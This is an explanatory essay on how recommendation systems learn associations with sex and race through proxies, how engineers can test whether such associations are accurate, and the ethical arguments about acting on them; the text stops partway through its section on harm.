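# Whether recommendation systems should use accurate but controversial associations

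## What recommendation systems learn and why some of it is controversial

Recommendation systems are software that chooses which items, people or advertisements to show a user, usually by predicting what the user will click, buy or like. Meetup, a site where people find local groups to join, faced the question of whether to suggest technology groups to women less often if women join them less often than men do. Shops, job boards and dating apps also use recommendation systems and face versions of the same question.

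The predictions rely on associations, which are learned regularities where knowing one thing about a user or item changes the predicted chance of another. Most associations are uncontroversial. People who buy a tent tend to buy a sleeping bag, for example, and nobody minds when a shop uses that fact. Other associations involve sex, race, religion or health, and people object to them even when the statistics are right. These cases are hard because ignoring an accurate association (one that holds in the population the system serves, and not only in its training data) will often make the predictions worse.

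### From a log of clicks to a ranked list

A recommendation system learns from a log of what users did. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues) divides the entries into views, clicks and purchases, which a site can collect by observing users, and ratings, which users have to supply. Sites have far more data of the first kind, but it is weaker evidence of what people like, since plenty of confirmed buyers leave one-star reviews. A missing click is weaker evidence still, because the user may never have seen the item. The log also records how users responded to what the system showed them, which creates a feedback loop in which the system's recommendations shape the data it uses to make later ones.

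The system uses the log to estimate how likely the user is to act on each candidate item, then sorts the candidates. The social network X (2026) has published a description of how its main feed does this. A model uses the user's history of likes, replies and shares to estimate the chance of fifteen actions for each post, from liking it to reporting it. The system multiplies each chance by a weight, adds the results and ranks the posts by their totals. Likes and replies have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a block has a weight of −10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a block scores 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, so it ranks below a post with a 12% chance of a like and no chance of a block, which scores 0.12.

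Platforms make a business decision about how much weight to give each kind of user action. KGI's *Better Feeds*, a report by a group of researchers and technologists, warns that some platforms favour clicks and likes over stronger signs of long-term value to the user, because short-term activity benefits companies that sell advertising. The system can predict clicks without an explanation of why people click. It uses any pattern that makes its predictions more accurate, whatever the pattern's origin.

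### How sex and race get in when nobody enters them

The simplest way to find associations is to count purchases. Suppose 200 of a shop's 10,000 customers have bought a camping stove. Of those 200, 100 have also bought bin bags and 40 a head torch. Based on raw counts, the shop should offer stove buyers bin bags, even though half of all its customers buy them. Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm* describes how to correct for this by comparing the buyers of one product with the average customer. Stove buyers buy bin bags at the average rate of 50%, so buying a stove doesn't help predict whether someone will buy bin bags. But 20% of stove buyers have bought a head torch, which is a strong association if only 3% of all customers have.

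Amazon took years to find a flaw in even that measure. People who buy any given product tend to buy a lot of everything, so two products could look related merely because heavy shoppers bought both. Amazon corrected for heavy buying. Buyers' sex and race can likewise be hidden traits that make unrelated products look related.

Collaborative filtering predicts a user's tastes from the behaviour of users who acted similarly. Suppose a newcomer to an events site has joined a yoga group and a book club. Of three earlier members, one joined yoga, the book club and pottery; another joined yoga and a Python programming group; the last joined Python and robotics. The site gives each earlier member one point for every group they share with the newcomer, so they get two, one and zero points. It then scores each new group by adding up its members' points. Pottery gets two points and Python gets one,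 so the site suggests pottery even though Python has more members.

Now suppose the site has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and its data don't include sex. Yoga attracts 30% of the women and 10% of the men, while Python attracts 10% of the women and 30% of the men. Within each sex, yoga members are as likely as everyone else to join Python. The yoga group then has 300 women and 100 men, of whom 30 women and 30 men are in Python. That is 60 out of 400, or 15%, compared with 20% for the whole site. The system therefore learns that yoga members are less likely than average to join Python, but only because most yoga members are women. If a user also belongs to a second group with the same make-up as yoga, and the two memberships are independent within each sex, the predicted chance drops to 12%, close to the 10% for women. The men in both groups get the same 12% prediction, though their actual chance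 is 30%.

The same thing happens with real data. In *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, Ekstrand and Kluver (2019) trained common collaborative filtering algorithms on readers' ratings and other reading records from BookCrossing, Amazon and GoodReads. They took the authors' genders from a separate library file and used them to examine the results, not to train the algorithms. Several algorithms still reproduced much of each reader's leaning, recommending more books by women to people who had rated more of them. The algorithms differed in how they did this, so a pattern in the reading data will not necessarily appear at full strength in the recommendations. Ekstrand and Kluver do not call the pattern good or bad. They point out that some learned patterns reflect real differences between users, while others may reflect discrimination in publishing or buying.

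The public evidence on race is thinner. Marc Faddoul, a researcher at Berkeley, experimented with TikTok and found that following a white man tended to bring suggestions of other white men. TikTok told BuzzFeed News that it could not replicate such results and that its suggestions depend on who follows whom. A BuzzFeed News reporter later saw much the same pattern after following Black creators, as she describes in *The "Bubble Effect" Means You May Not See That Much Protest Content*. These tests are too small to show much about how common the pattern is, but TikTok's explanation doesn't rule it out. If the people who follow one Black creator mostly follow other Black creators, data on who follows whom carries information about race.

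### Grundy, whose assumptions were in plain sight

Early designers wrote such associations by hand. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) describes Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian and suggested novels. When a new user typed in the name "John", it triggered a stereotype called MAN, and Grundy assumed he had a high tolerance for violence and suffering, a taste for thrills and fast plots, and a dislike of romance. On a scale from −5 to +5, a sample profile of a female user lists her tolerance for violence as −5 and her interest in romance as +3, and gives the stereotype WOMAN as the reason for both. When John described himself as Jewish, among other things, Grundy inferred that he was politically liberal and interested in God. It corrected the entry on God after he said he was not interested.

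Grundy's 23 users thought 102 of its 141 suggestions looked good, compared with 54 of 114 books that it picked at random. This tested the whole profile, so it doesn't show whether the guesses about men and women helped. Rich herself wrote of the "prejudices of its designer" and let the program adjust its stereotypes with use. The MAN stereotype soon changed because the men who used Grundy liked calmer, more literary books than it predicted. Rich attributed this to the difference between American men at large and the male intellectuals who had tried the program. *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (Beel, 2015) gives the usual objection to the method, that it pigeonholes people. For example, some men are interested in romance, even though many aren't.

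Still, a critic of Grundy could find the line about men and romance and delete it. X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from its feed. Its system could learn an association about men without anyone writing it, so there may be no line to delete. Finding a learned association usually requires comparing what different groups of users receive.

### The terms of the dispute

A protected attribute is a trait, such as sex, race, religion or age, for which the law restricts unequal treatment. A proxy is permitted data that carries information about a protected attribute. Yoga membership was a proxy for sex on the events site, as was the name "John" in Grundy, and a postcode can be a proxy for race. Deleting the column marked "sex" therefore achieves little when good proxies remain.

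A sensitive inference uses ordinary behaviour to predict something private, such as pregnancy, illness or sexual orientation. The law may or may not protect the trait. These inferences trouble people because the user never disclosed the trait.

Statistical discrimination means treating people differently because of a true average difference between their groups. The events site would be doing this if it showed the Python group to fewer women because 10% of women and 30% of men join. Even if the figures are right and nobody at the site dislikes women, this would disadvantage women who would have joined but weren't shown the group.

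Lawyers instead distinguish between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, as when a site ranks a job advertisement lower for every account it lists as female. Indirect discrimination is applying a seemingly neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Ranking the same advertisement by past clicks could qualify if women see it much less often as a result and the employer or site has no good enough reason for the method. American law uses the roughly corresponding terms disparate treatment and disparate impact.

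### Four kinds of controversy

Some pairings insult or endanger people. For example, a shop learns that buyers of one dangerous product also buy another and offers the two together, as Amazon's automatic pairings have done. Other recommendations expose private facts, as when a pram advertisement on a shared family computer reveals a pregnancy. A system can also make access to opportunities unequal, for instance by showing an engineering vacancy to fewer women because men click on such vacancies more. It can also pass on the prejudices of other users. At the Dutch dating app Breeze, the worry was that people's preference for their own ethnic group could leave minority members with fewer introductions.

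Complaints are a poor guide to which of these problems a company has. Someone who gets an insulting suggestion can take a screenshot, but a woman who never saw a job advertisement has no such evidence, and a dating-app user whom the system rarely shows to others may conclude that nobody likes him. In those cases the harm comes from exposure, meaning how often a system shows an item, person or advertisement, and to whom. Only the operator, or an outsider who runs a test, is likely to notice.

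### True, believable, usable

People who argue about these cases tend to conflate three questions: whether the association is true, whether it is acceptable to believe it, and whether a system may act on it.

Whether an association is true is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the population and on what the log records. Grundy's stereotype of men did not fit the men who used Grundy, though it may have fitted American men in general. A site's log can show that women join fewer technology groups without showing that they want to join fewer.

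A statistic about a group justifies only some beliefs about its members. If 10% of women on a site join the Python group, it is reasonable to think that a woman picked at random probably won't, but not to conclude that a particular woman has no interest in programming, still less that women have no talent for it. Some philosophers go further and hold that a belief about a person based on her group can wrong her even when the evidence supports it. We don't need to suppose that software has beliefs of this kind, because the engineers who read the statistics do, and so do the users who draw conclusions from what they see.

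When a recommendation system acts on an association, its wrong guesses affect people. Beel recounts that researchers at Yahoo noticed that women who searched for "Wagner" usually wanted the composer, while men usually wanted the paint sprayer. The researchers changed the results to match the searcher's sex, and satisfaction rose. A man who wanted the composer lost a few seconds, but if the system had used an equally accurate difference between men and women to decide who saw a job vacancy, a wrong guess could have made someone miss out on a job.

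Showing that an association is accurate doesn't settle whether a recommendation system should use it, though people often argue as if it did. Critics make the reverse mistake when they infer from an objectionable use that the association must be inaccurate. If someone then checks the data and the association holds up, the critics seem to have lost the argument, even though their objection to the use never depended on the data being wrong.

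A decision-maker should normally check first whether the association is true. Dropping a false one needs no ethical argument, because it loses no accuracy. If the association is true, the decision-maker should write down exactly what it supports about an individual user, which is generally a modest shift in probability and much less than the stereotype. Only then should they ask whether the system may act on that shift, given how much harm a wrong guess would do and to whom. The exception is a dangerous association. If a shop finds that its site recommends the ingredients of a weapon together, it should remove the pairing immediately and check later whether customers really do buy them together.

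## Checking that an association is accurate

Several things can make a site's log show that women join technology groups less often than men, and some of them make the pattern useless for recommendations. The log may record something other than what the company cares about. Sex may only be a proxy for better evidence that the site already has. The site may have caused the difference through what it showed people. Or the pattern may hold for most users but not for a minority with unusual tastes. An engineer can test for each of these faults, mostly with data the company already has.

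### What a click is evidence of

Anyone testing an association should first name the outcome it is supposed to predict. A user might click on a technology group out of interest, out of curiosity or by accident, so the click doesn't show whether they would enjoy the group. Similarly, a click on a job advertisement doesn't show whether the person could do the job.

Whether an association exists can depend on which outcome the site predicts. Suppose 8% of men and 4% of women join a technology group when the site suggests it, but only a quarter of those men still attend three months later, compared with half of those women. Men are twice as likely to join, but 2% of each sex become lasting members. The site will therefore find an accurate association with sex if it predicts joining, but not if it predicts lasting attendance.

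Some outcomes depend heavily on what other people do. In *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) ask whether the number of sales closed is an objective measure of a salesperson, given that customers may respond better to some salespeople than to others. They also point out that users may click the first search result because it comes first. If a site usually lists technology groups first for men and fifth for women, men will probably click on them more often than women do, even if both are equally interested.

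Missing clicks are even harder to interpret. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which covers work on Microsoft's advertising system, avoids this problem by labelling the relevance of each pairing of a search and an advertisement under a fixed standard, whether or not anyone saw the advertisement. An events site could use a cruder method and ask a random sample of users which groups they would like to hear about. If men and women differ much less in their answers than in their clicks, the clicks were probably measuring something besides interest.

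### Why a good ranking score is not enough

The predicted chances should match how often the outcome occurs. A system is calibrated if about 80% of the cases it gives an 80% chance turn out positive, and likewise for every other prediction. In symbols, E[Y | S] = S, where S is the predicted chance and Y is 1 if the user joins and 0 otherwise.

Companies often quote a ranking score instead. A common one, called AUC, is the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one. It depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every prediction wouldn't change it. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems*, measured both AUC and the error in predicted click rates on a public log of advertising clicks. Within bands of similar predictions, their uncorrected model missed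 the actual click rate by an average of 4.1 percentage points. A standard correction that preserves the order cut the error to 0.9 points and left the AUC at 0.7413. A good ranking score therefore doesn't show that a predicted gap between men and women is the right size.

The size of a prediction matters when a system uses it in calculations. For example, if X's weighted feed overestimates the chance that a user will take one action on a post, it can rank that post above a better one.

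An average may not show where a model's errors fall. *Rethinking Positional Encoding and Interaction Granularity for CTR Prediction* (2026) describes a model that predicted a 46.7% rate of positive responses to short videos, when the true rate was 37.7%. In one setting, which supplied 19% of the test cases, the model predicted 36.1% when the true rate was 11.6%. An engineer checking an association with sex should compare predictions with outcomes for men and women separately. If the model overstates the rate for men and understates it for women, the errors can cancel out in the total.

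The check also has to cover the cases the system will act on. In Microsoft's advertising system, Somani and colleagues found an average calibration error of 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points when the model scored the advertisements. After filters removed some of them, the error among the rest was about 8 points, even though the model was unchanged. The filters used information that the scores lacked, and the advertisements they kept were less relevant than their scores implied. An events site that first filters groups by distance or activity could have the same problem, so it should test its predictions on the groups that remain.

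Old logs are also a weak test because they mostly cover what an earlier system showed. If that system rarely suggested technology groups to women, the log contains few cases of women responding to them, and the women in those cases may be unusual. A new model can score well on such a log by reproducing the old system's pattern of suggestions. A better test is to show some suggestions at random to a small share of users and see whether the model's predictions hold for them.

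Even a perfectly calibrated model can be improved. In the earlier yoga example, the 15% chance of joining Python was correct for yoga members as a whole, but the figure was 10% for the women and 30% for the men. Learning algorithms also have no general way to separate knowledge from stereotypes, and Barocas and colleagues add that a calibrated model will, by default, reproduce any disparities in its data.

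### When better evidence makes sex redundant

A hypothetical site has 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and 1,800 of the men and 600 of the women have searched for programming. Among both men and women, 30% of those who have searched for it join a technology group, compared with 1% of those who haven't.

| Users | Number | Join | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who searched | 1,800 | 540 | 30% |
| Women who searched | 600 | 180 | 30% |
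| Men who did not search | 8,200 | 82 | 1% |
| Women who did not search | 9,400 | 94 | 1% |

Of 10,000 men and 10,000 women, 622 men (6.22%) and 274 women (2.74%) join. The difference is real, and a system that predicted from sex alone would be perfectly calibrated for each sex. It would still be a poor system, because it would give a woman who had searched for programming a 2.74% chance of joining when her actual chance is 30%, and a man who hadn't searched a 6.22% chance when his is 1%.

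Once the site knows whether a user made the search, also knowing the user's sex doesn't improve the prediction. Statisticians say that the search "screens off" sex. The search is also a much better predictor than sex. If the site suggests the group to the 2,400 searchers, 720 of them join, compared with about 149 if it suggests the group to 2,400 men chosen at random.

To test for screening off, an engineer can train the system with and without sex as an input and compare the predictions on users left out of the training. If including sex doesn't improve the predictions, the site can drop it without losing accuracy. Men will still see the group more often, because 18% of them have searched for programming, compared with 6% of women. The site may have reason to worry about that gap too, but its suggestions will at least depend on what each user did, and a woman who has searched for programming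 will get the same suggestion as a man who has.

Sex is still predictive for new users because they have no search history. Assuming they resemble existing users, the best estimate is 6.22% for a new man and 2.74% for a new woman. Real systems can benefit from this kind of information. *A Generic Coordinate Descent Framework for Learning from Implicit Feedback* (2016) reports a test on users whose entire history the researchers had withheld. A model that used age, sex, country and device did about twice as well as the baselines, some of which could only suggest the most popular items. But the test didn't separate sex from the other three attributes, so country or age may account for most of the improvement. *Gender In Gender Out* (2022), which examined sex, age, occupation and location, found that such attributes do not always improve recommendations.

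A company that wants to use new users' sex to choose their recommendations should measure how much this improves recommendations on its own service, beyond what its other data about those users allows. It should also measure how quickly the benefit fades as they search and click. Asking new users to pick a few interests when they sign up might remove most of the benefit on the first day.

### Apparent differences in what users receive

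The same method helps explain why a system's output differs between groups. Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) built *FairTest*, a tool that looks for such differences and lets developers test possible explanations. They trained a film recommender on a million ratings from 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film-rating site, and had it recommend 50 new films to each user. Men received films with slightly higher average ratings than women, and older users received higher-rated films than younger ones. The correlations were 0.02 for sex and 0.10 for age, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

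That could mean the system served women and young people worse, or that they were more likely to enjoy films that most others rate poorly. Horror films and comedies, for example, get consistently lower ratings than documentaries and dramas. To separate these explanations, the researchers divided users by whether the films they had rated in the past had above-average or below-average scores, and looked for differences within each half. The difference between the sexes was no longer statistically significant, and the correlation with age fell to 0.04. The age result is more informative because the sex difference was tiny to begin with. Past taste accounted for much, but not all, of the age difference.

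Comparing people in similar circumstances can even reverse a difference between groups. Tramèr and colleagues also ran their tool on graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. In the half of the data they used for testing, the university admitted 48% of the men and 32% of the women. But the only department with a significant difference admitted 85% of the women and 63% of the men. Women had applied more to departments that rejected most applicants.

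Deciding which facts to hold fixed takes judgement. The choice of department explains the Berkeley gap arithmetically, but not why women applied where they did. Barocas and colleagues raise a similar problem with years of programming experience, which are relevant to a programming job but also reflect stereotypes about who should take up programming. Searches for programming could reflect those stereotypes too. Screening off shows that a site doesn't need a user's sex to make its prediction, but it doesn't explain why the search is more common among men.

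Better evidence often removes only part of a difference. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had three large language models choose 10 posts at a time from sets of 100. The posts came from 1,000 people who had described themselves in a survey, but in the basic test the models received only the text. For all three models, the share of chosen posts by Black authors was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points lower than in an even-handed selection. After the researchers allowed for topic, length, tone and similar features, that difference remained significant for only one model. Differences between male and female authors shrank but remained for all three.

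The 78 initially significant differences shrank by a median of 32.8%, and 25 were no longer significant. The differences that remain may come from unmeasured features of the writing or from traces of the author's identity in the text. An engineer left with such differences can't yet tell whether the system responds to what people write or to who they are, and should look for better measures before deciding.

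Searching through many groups also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, an engineer who compares 100 pairs of identical groups should expect about five pairs to look different by chance. To deal with this, FairTest searches for suspicious groups in one part of the data, tests them on another part and applies a stricter threshold when there are many tests. In a simulation of online pricing at Staples, an office retailer, the search flagged 224 groups of customers, and only 100 passed the test. Developers must also say in advance how many rounds of investigation they plan, so that the tool can set aside fresh data for each. Otherwise they would be testing a new explanation on the data that led them to it.

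### When the system makes its own evidence

Suppose two groups of users, A and B, are equally interested in an item and click on it 10% of the time they see it. By accident, the system gives A 600 of the first 1,000 showings and B 400, so A clicks 60 times and B clicks 40 times. If the system divides each later batch of 1,000 showings in proportion to the clicks from the previous batch, A will keep getting 600, and each new batch of clicks will seem to justify the skew.

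Systems that favour the leader more than proportionately make things worse. Suppose the site shares exposure in proportion to the square of the click counts. Since 60² is 3,600 and 40² is 1,600, A's share rises to 69.2%, then to 83.5% and 96.2% in the next two rounds. By then A produces about 25 clicks for every click from B, and anyone looking only at the totals would conclude that B had no interest in the item.

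Comparing click rates exposes the error. A clicked on 60 of 600 showings and B on 40 of 400, which is 10% for both. This check takes little work, and engineers should run it before debating what a group likes. It can mislead if the showings aren't comparable, for example if B saw the item further down the page. It also becomes unreliable as exposure shrinks. With 3.8% of the showings, B sees the item only 38 times and clicks about four times, so two clicks more or fewer would move its rate to 16% or 5%.

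A system can escape the loop by showing some items whose appeal to a user is uncertain. The review *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) argues that variety in such cases can improve learning and make exposure fairer. An initial skew is a realistic worry, since experiments with job advertisements have found skewed exposure that the advertisers did not request.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence from a live system. For one week, between 1 and 5 a.m., a short-video platform showed randomly chosen users more videos of celebrities telling them to go to sleep, in the hope of reducing late-night viewing. Late-night use rose by 14.75% instead, and eight weeks after the campaign it was still 3.6% higher than in the control group. The campaign had directly altered at most about one recommendation in 400.

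Luo and colleagues think the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It seldom showed them any, so it collected little data to correct the estimate until the campaign supplied more. The mix of recommendations supports this, because for weeks afterwards these users received relatively more videos about games and sport and fewer about books. But the researchers inferred the system's learning from such patterns, and some users may instead have got into the habit of staying up. A mistakenly low estimate of women's interest in technology could persist in the same way, although the experiment didn't examine sex or race.

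Simulations let researchers follow these loops for longer. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), one make-up remover got slightly more exposure during the first two rounds, and its lead in likes kept growing after the extra exposure stopped. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used purchase records from Amazon and listening records from Last.fm to simulate people who sometimes follow recommendations from a regularly retrained system. In the final results, people who followed recommendations more often seemed to consume a wider variety of things, but each person's consumption had narrowed over time under every algorithm tested. Simulated users follow rules that the researchers wrote, so these results are better evidence of how a loop can work than of how large its effect is on a real site.

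Sometimes a feedback loop can be detected only with outside data. Barocas and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Lum and Isaac that simulated the use of software that predicts where crime will occur. Using police records from Oakland, the software would have targeted Black people for drug policing at roughly twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. In the simulation, extra policing produced extra records, which led the software to send more police to the same places. It took separate figures on drug use to show that the difference in recorded crime was misleading.

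A feedback loop can also change people until the association becomes true. If women rarely see technology groups and stop looking for them, their click rate will eventually fall, and comparing rates will no longer reveal the cause. The site could check whether the gap between men and women is wider among long-standing users than among newcomers. A wider gap would suggest a loop but not prove it, since people who stay on a site may differ from those who leave. Showing technology groups to a random set of women for several months would be a stronger test.

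### Users with unusual combinations of interests

An association can pass all these checks on average and still be wrong for particular users. Barocas and colleagues give the example of companies that treat uncommon names as a sign of a fake account. In a culture where most people have unique names, a common name is more suspicious. A model trained mainly on data from other cultures will wrongly treat the unique names as suspicious, and an overall error rate of 5% could hide this mistake.

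Collaborative filtering can have a version of the problem that is harder to fix. In *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems*, Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021) studied systems that represent each user and each item by a single list of numbers, called a vector. The system predicts how much a user will like an item by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. It then recommends the items with the highest scores.

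In an invented example, an events site gives the Python group the vector (1, 0) and the pottery group (−1, 0), because people who like one usually dislike the other. The film club has (0, 1) and the running club (0, −1). For a user with the vector (a, b), Python scores a, pottery −a, film b and running −b. Each group can come first for some user, but no user can have Python and pottery as a clear top two. If a is positive, pottery's score is negative, while film or running scores at least zero, so pottery ranks third or lower. If a is negative, the same is true of Python. If a is zero, film or running beats them both unless all four groups tie.

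Guo and colleagues call a set of items jointly accessible if some user vector would lead the system to recommend that set. They proved that a single-vector system can be able to recommend every item individually and still have sets of items that it can never recommend together. Their general test is to add up the item vectors in each possible set and plot the totals. A set is jointly accessible only if its total lies at a corner of the shape that encloses all the totals. The vectors for Python and pottery add up to (0, 0), which is in the middle of the shape, so the system can never recommend the two together.

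More data from the user won't help. If someone loves both the pottery and Python groups, rating pottery highly moves their vector towards pottery and away from Python, because other users' tastes put the two groups at opposite ends.

Giving each user several vectors eases the problem. The system scores an item with each of the user's vectors and keeps the highest score. A user with the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) gets a score of 1 for both Python and pottery and 0 for the other two, so both favourites reach the top. Guo and colleagues proved that if each user has at least as many vectors as the list has places, and every item is accessible on its own, then every combination is accessible. The proof guarantees that suitable vectors exist, but not that training will find them.

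Their simulations suggest that users with mixed interests lose most under the single-vector method. Of the 20,000 simulated users, a fifth liked both a minority topic and one of four majority topics. Based on these users' true tastes, about 45% of their top-two recommendations should have come from the minority topic. Under the single-vector system, more than 99% did, and none of these users ever got one item from each kind of topic. The researchers designed these users to have two separate interests, which partly explains the size of the effect.

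Real data show a similar pattern, though less conclusively. Among the 400 most popular films on MovieLens, the system recommended only 8.1% of the possible pairs as any user's top two, even though 89% of the films appeared in somebody's recommendations. Nobody knows how many users would have wanted the missing pairs, and a longer list could include more combinations. A company can check its own system by finding users who have repeatedly chosen items from two rarely combined topics and seeing whether their recommendations include both. For example, if a woman on the events site regularly attends both yoga and programming events but gets only yoga suggestions, the system is overriding good evidence about her, even if the association between the two groups is accurate for the site as a whole.

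## Whether accuracy is enough to justify acting

Two invented cases help test the arguments about whether a site may act on an association that has passed all these checks. In the first, a film site knows nothing about its new users except their sex. Women watch 30% of the romances it suggests and men watch 15%, so it suggests more romances to women. In the second, the events site expects 6.22% of new men and 2.74% of new women to join a technology group, so it suggests these groups only to the men. The figures are right in both cases. Many people would accept the first practice and object to the second, and a good ethical account should either explain that difference or show that it is a mistake.

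### The case for using a sound generalisation

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer made the best-known case for using accurate associations in his book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). In one of his examples, many American towns banned pit bulls after a rash of attacks in the 1980s, and owners protested that this stigmatised good-natured dogs because of a vicious few. Schauer answered that the law may reasonably single out such breeds because they are more likely to attack (Harvard Gazette, 2003). His argument requires only that pit bulls attack more often than other dogs, even if most pit bulls never attack.

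Judging each dog by its own behaviour would also require the town to generalise. Someone who sees a dog attack a doll and keeps it away from children is assuming that dogs that attack dolls are more likely to attack children. Course slides from the teaching site Data Responsibly quote Schauer's conclusion that "all evidence is in the final analysis probabilistic". Refusing to generalise also harms people, because a town that tries to be fair to dogs by waiting for each one to bite someone before it acts leaves people unprotected from the first bite.

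Another argument, based on efficiency, is that group statistics are useful and easy to obtain. Hinsch, in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues that employers have a legitimate interest in reliable signs of how a candidate will perform, so they may reasonably consider visible traits that predict performance, even if they don't care about the traits themselves. Insurers already set drivers' premiums by group, and Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) reports Schauer's observation that most people accept this as a fact of life.

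Ignoring a trait can reverse a conclusion. Prindle Institute's *Stereotyping and Statistical Generalization* describes a class exercise about a man called Steve, whose personality seems to suit a librarian better than a farmer. The United States has about two million farmers and fewer than 150,000 librarians. About 20% of the librarians and 70% of the farmers are men. Even if the description fits librarians 20 times as often as farmers, Steve is more than twice as likely to be a farmer. Without the figures on sex, the same calculation would make him about one and a half times as likely to be a librarian as a farmer. A student asked whether it was morally troubling to reason from gender stereotypes like this, although the class's conclusion had no effect on Steve.

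For the film site these arguments are strong, because users get better suggestions and nobody loses much. The events site is a harder case. For every 10,000 new women, hiding the technology groups spares 9,726 of them an irrelevant suggestion but keeps 274 from seeing a group they would have joined. Counting the victims on both sides, as Schauer recommends, may therefore favour showing the groups to everyone. *The Ethics and Etiquette of Statistical Discrimination*, a blog post, allows for such cases. It calls a norm of "give people a chance" plausible when following it sacrifices little, and compares it to letting another driver merge in front of you. The post also notes that some institutions promise not to use group statistics, as universities do when they grade students only on their classwork. A site that tells users its suggestions depend on their own activity has made a similar promise.

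In *It's Not Bias When Artificial Intelligence Tells Us Something True and Uncomfortable*, Miessler (2017) argues that an algorithm is biased only if it fails to represent reality. He imagines a system that suggests a skin-whitening product to a woman in Shanghai because many women like her want it. Campaigners in San Francisco might call the system biased, but the product could be a good match for her. Miessler worries that companies will apologise for an algorithm as if it were broken when its output was merely unwelcome.

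He is right that these are different faults, and a company that confuses them will waste time looking for errors in sound data. But his definition settles only what to call the output, not whether to act on it. Miessler seems to accept this, since he says companies may remove offensive results as a product decision, though he expects them to face fierce competition. (The US government has argued that changing accurate output can deceive users, which is a separate objection.)

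What counts as accurate also depends on what the company chose to predict. Cofone (2025) makes this point in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* against people who treat a model's output as a direct report of the truth. In an earlier example, the gap between men and women disappeared when the site predicted who would stay in a technology group rather than who would join.

### Judging someone by their group

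The most familiar objection is that people deserve to be seen as individuals. Hinsch, in *Differences That Make a Difference*, describes an employer who knows that more women than men give up promising careers for family reasons, and so hesitates to promote a woman who has never considered it. She might say, "Don't judge me by my group!" Hinsch thinks that statistical profiling is a universal feature of human thought and not wrong in itself, although an accurate profile can still be unfair.

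Taken literally, the woman's demand would rule out nearly every prediction, including that someone who enjoyed three horror films will enjoy a fourth. Philosophers have therefore looked for narrower versions. Munch and Knudsen compare two in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, using the case of Parker, a college's head of admissions. Parker glances at Muhammad's CV and rejects him because he takes the name as a sign that Muhammad belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate.

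According to the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether statistical or not. Parker failed to do this, since he could have learned more from the rest of the CV than from the name. The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson objects that this account reduces a particular way of mistreating a person to a breach of a general duty to be careful with evidence.

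Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, bases the duty on autonomy instead. He allows generalising, but thinks we should give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has shaped her life through her own choices, and shouldn't predict her choices in a way that belittles her capacity to make them. Munch and Knudsen reply that disregard for autonomy and disregard for individuality don't always occur together. For example, a jailer who locks someone up unjustly violates the prisoner's autonomy without judging him by his group. They would rather ask whether we have paid attention to the person's agency, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions behind what he does.

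On any of these accounts, the events site would wrong a woman who had searched for programming if it hid technology groups from her because of her sex. It would be ignoring better evidence and a choice she had made. The site could respect her without losing accuracy, because her sex adds nothing to the prediction once the site knows about the search. But a woman who has just joined hasn't made any choices on the site. Starting from an average, whether for films or for technology groups, isn't clearly wrong on any of the accounts, as long as the site soon relies on what she does instead. Hiding the groups is harder to defend than ranking them lower, because she can't correct the site's guess by clicking on a group it never shows her.

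Judith Jarvis Thomson drew a different distinction in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). In her example, a taxi forces a woman off the road at night, and the only evidence of which company ran it is that Red Cab runs six in ten of the town's taxis. Red Cab is probably responsible, yet it seems unjust for a court to hold the company liable on that basis. Thomson argued that testimony from someone who saw a red taxi would be different because the taxi's colour would have helped to cause the testimony, whereas Red Cab's market share has no such connection with the accident.

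Her test implies that a recommendation site can rely entirely on users' behaviour and still judge them by their group. A woman's interest in programming can cause her to search for it, so the search is individual evidence of that interest. Joining a yoga group is also something she did, but in the earlier example it predicted less interest in Python only because most yoga members were women. It is therefore no better evidence of her own view of programming than her sex is.

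The distinction is difficult to sustain, however. Liu and Liang (2020), who defend a version of it, consider someone who infers that two people are a couple because one calls the other "sweetie". This apparently individual evidence is persuasive only because people who use the word this way are usually couples. Thomson was also writing about courts. Nobody needs individual evidence to suggest a film, and an unwanted suggestion of a technology group doesn't accuse anyone of anything. Her argument has more force when a system withholds something important.

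### Who is worse off

Harm explains the difference between the film site and the events site more directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes Lippert-Rasmussen's view that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, and that harm to people who are already badly off matters more. Much of this harm builds up from many small acts. A poor film suggestion wastes an evening at most, but a woman who never hears about a programming group may miss out on skills, contacts and eventually a job. She may also have missed similar chances elsewhere.

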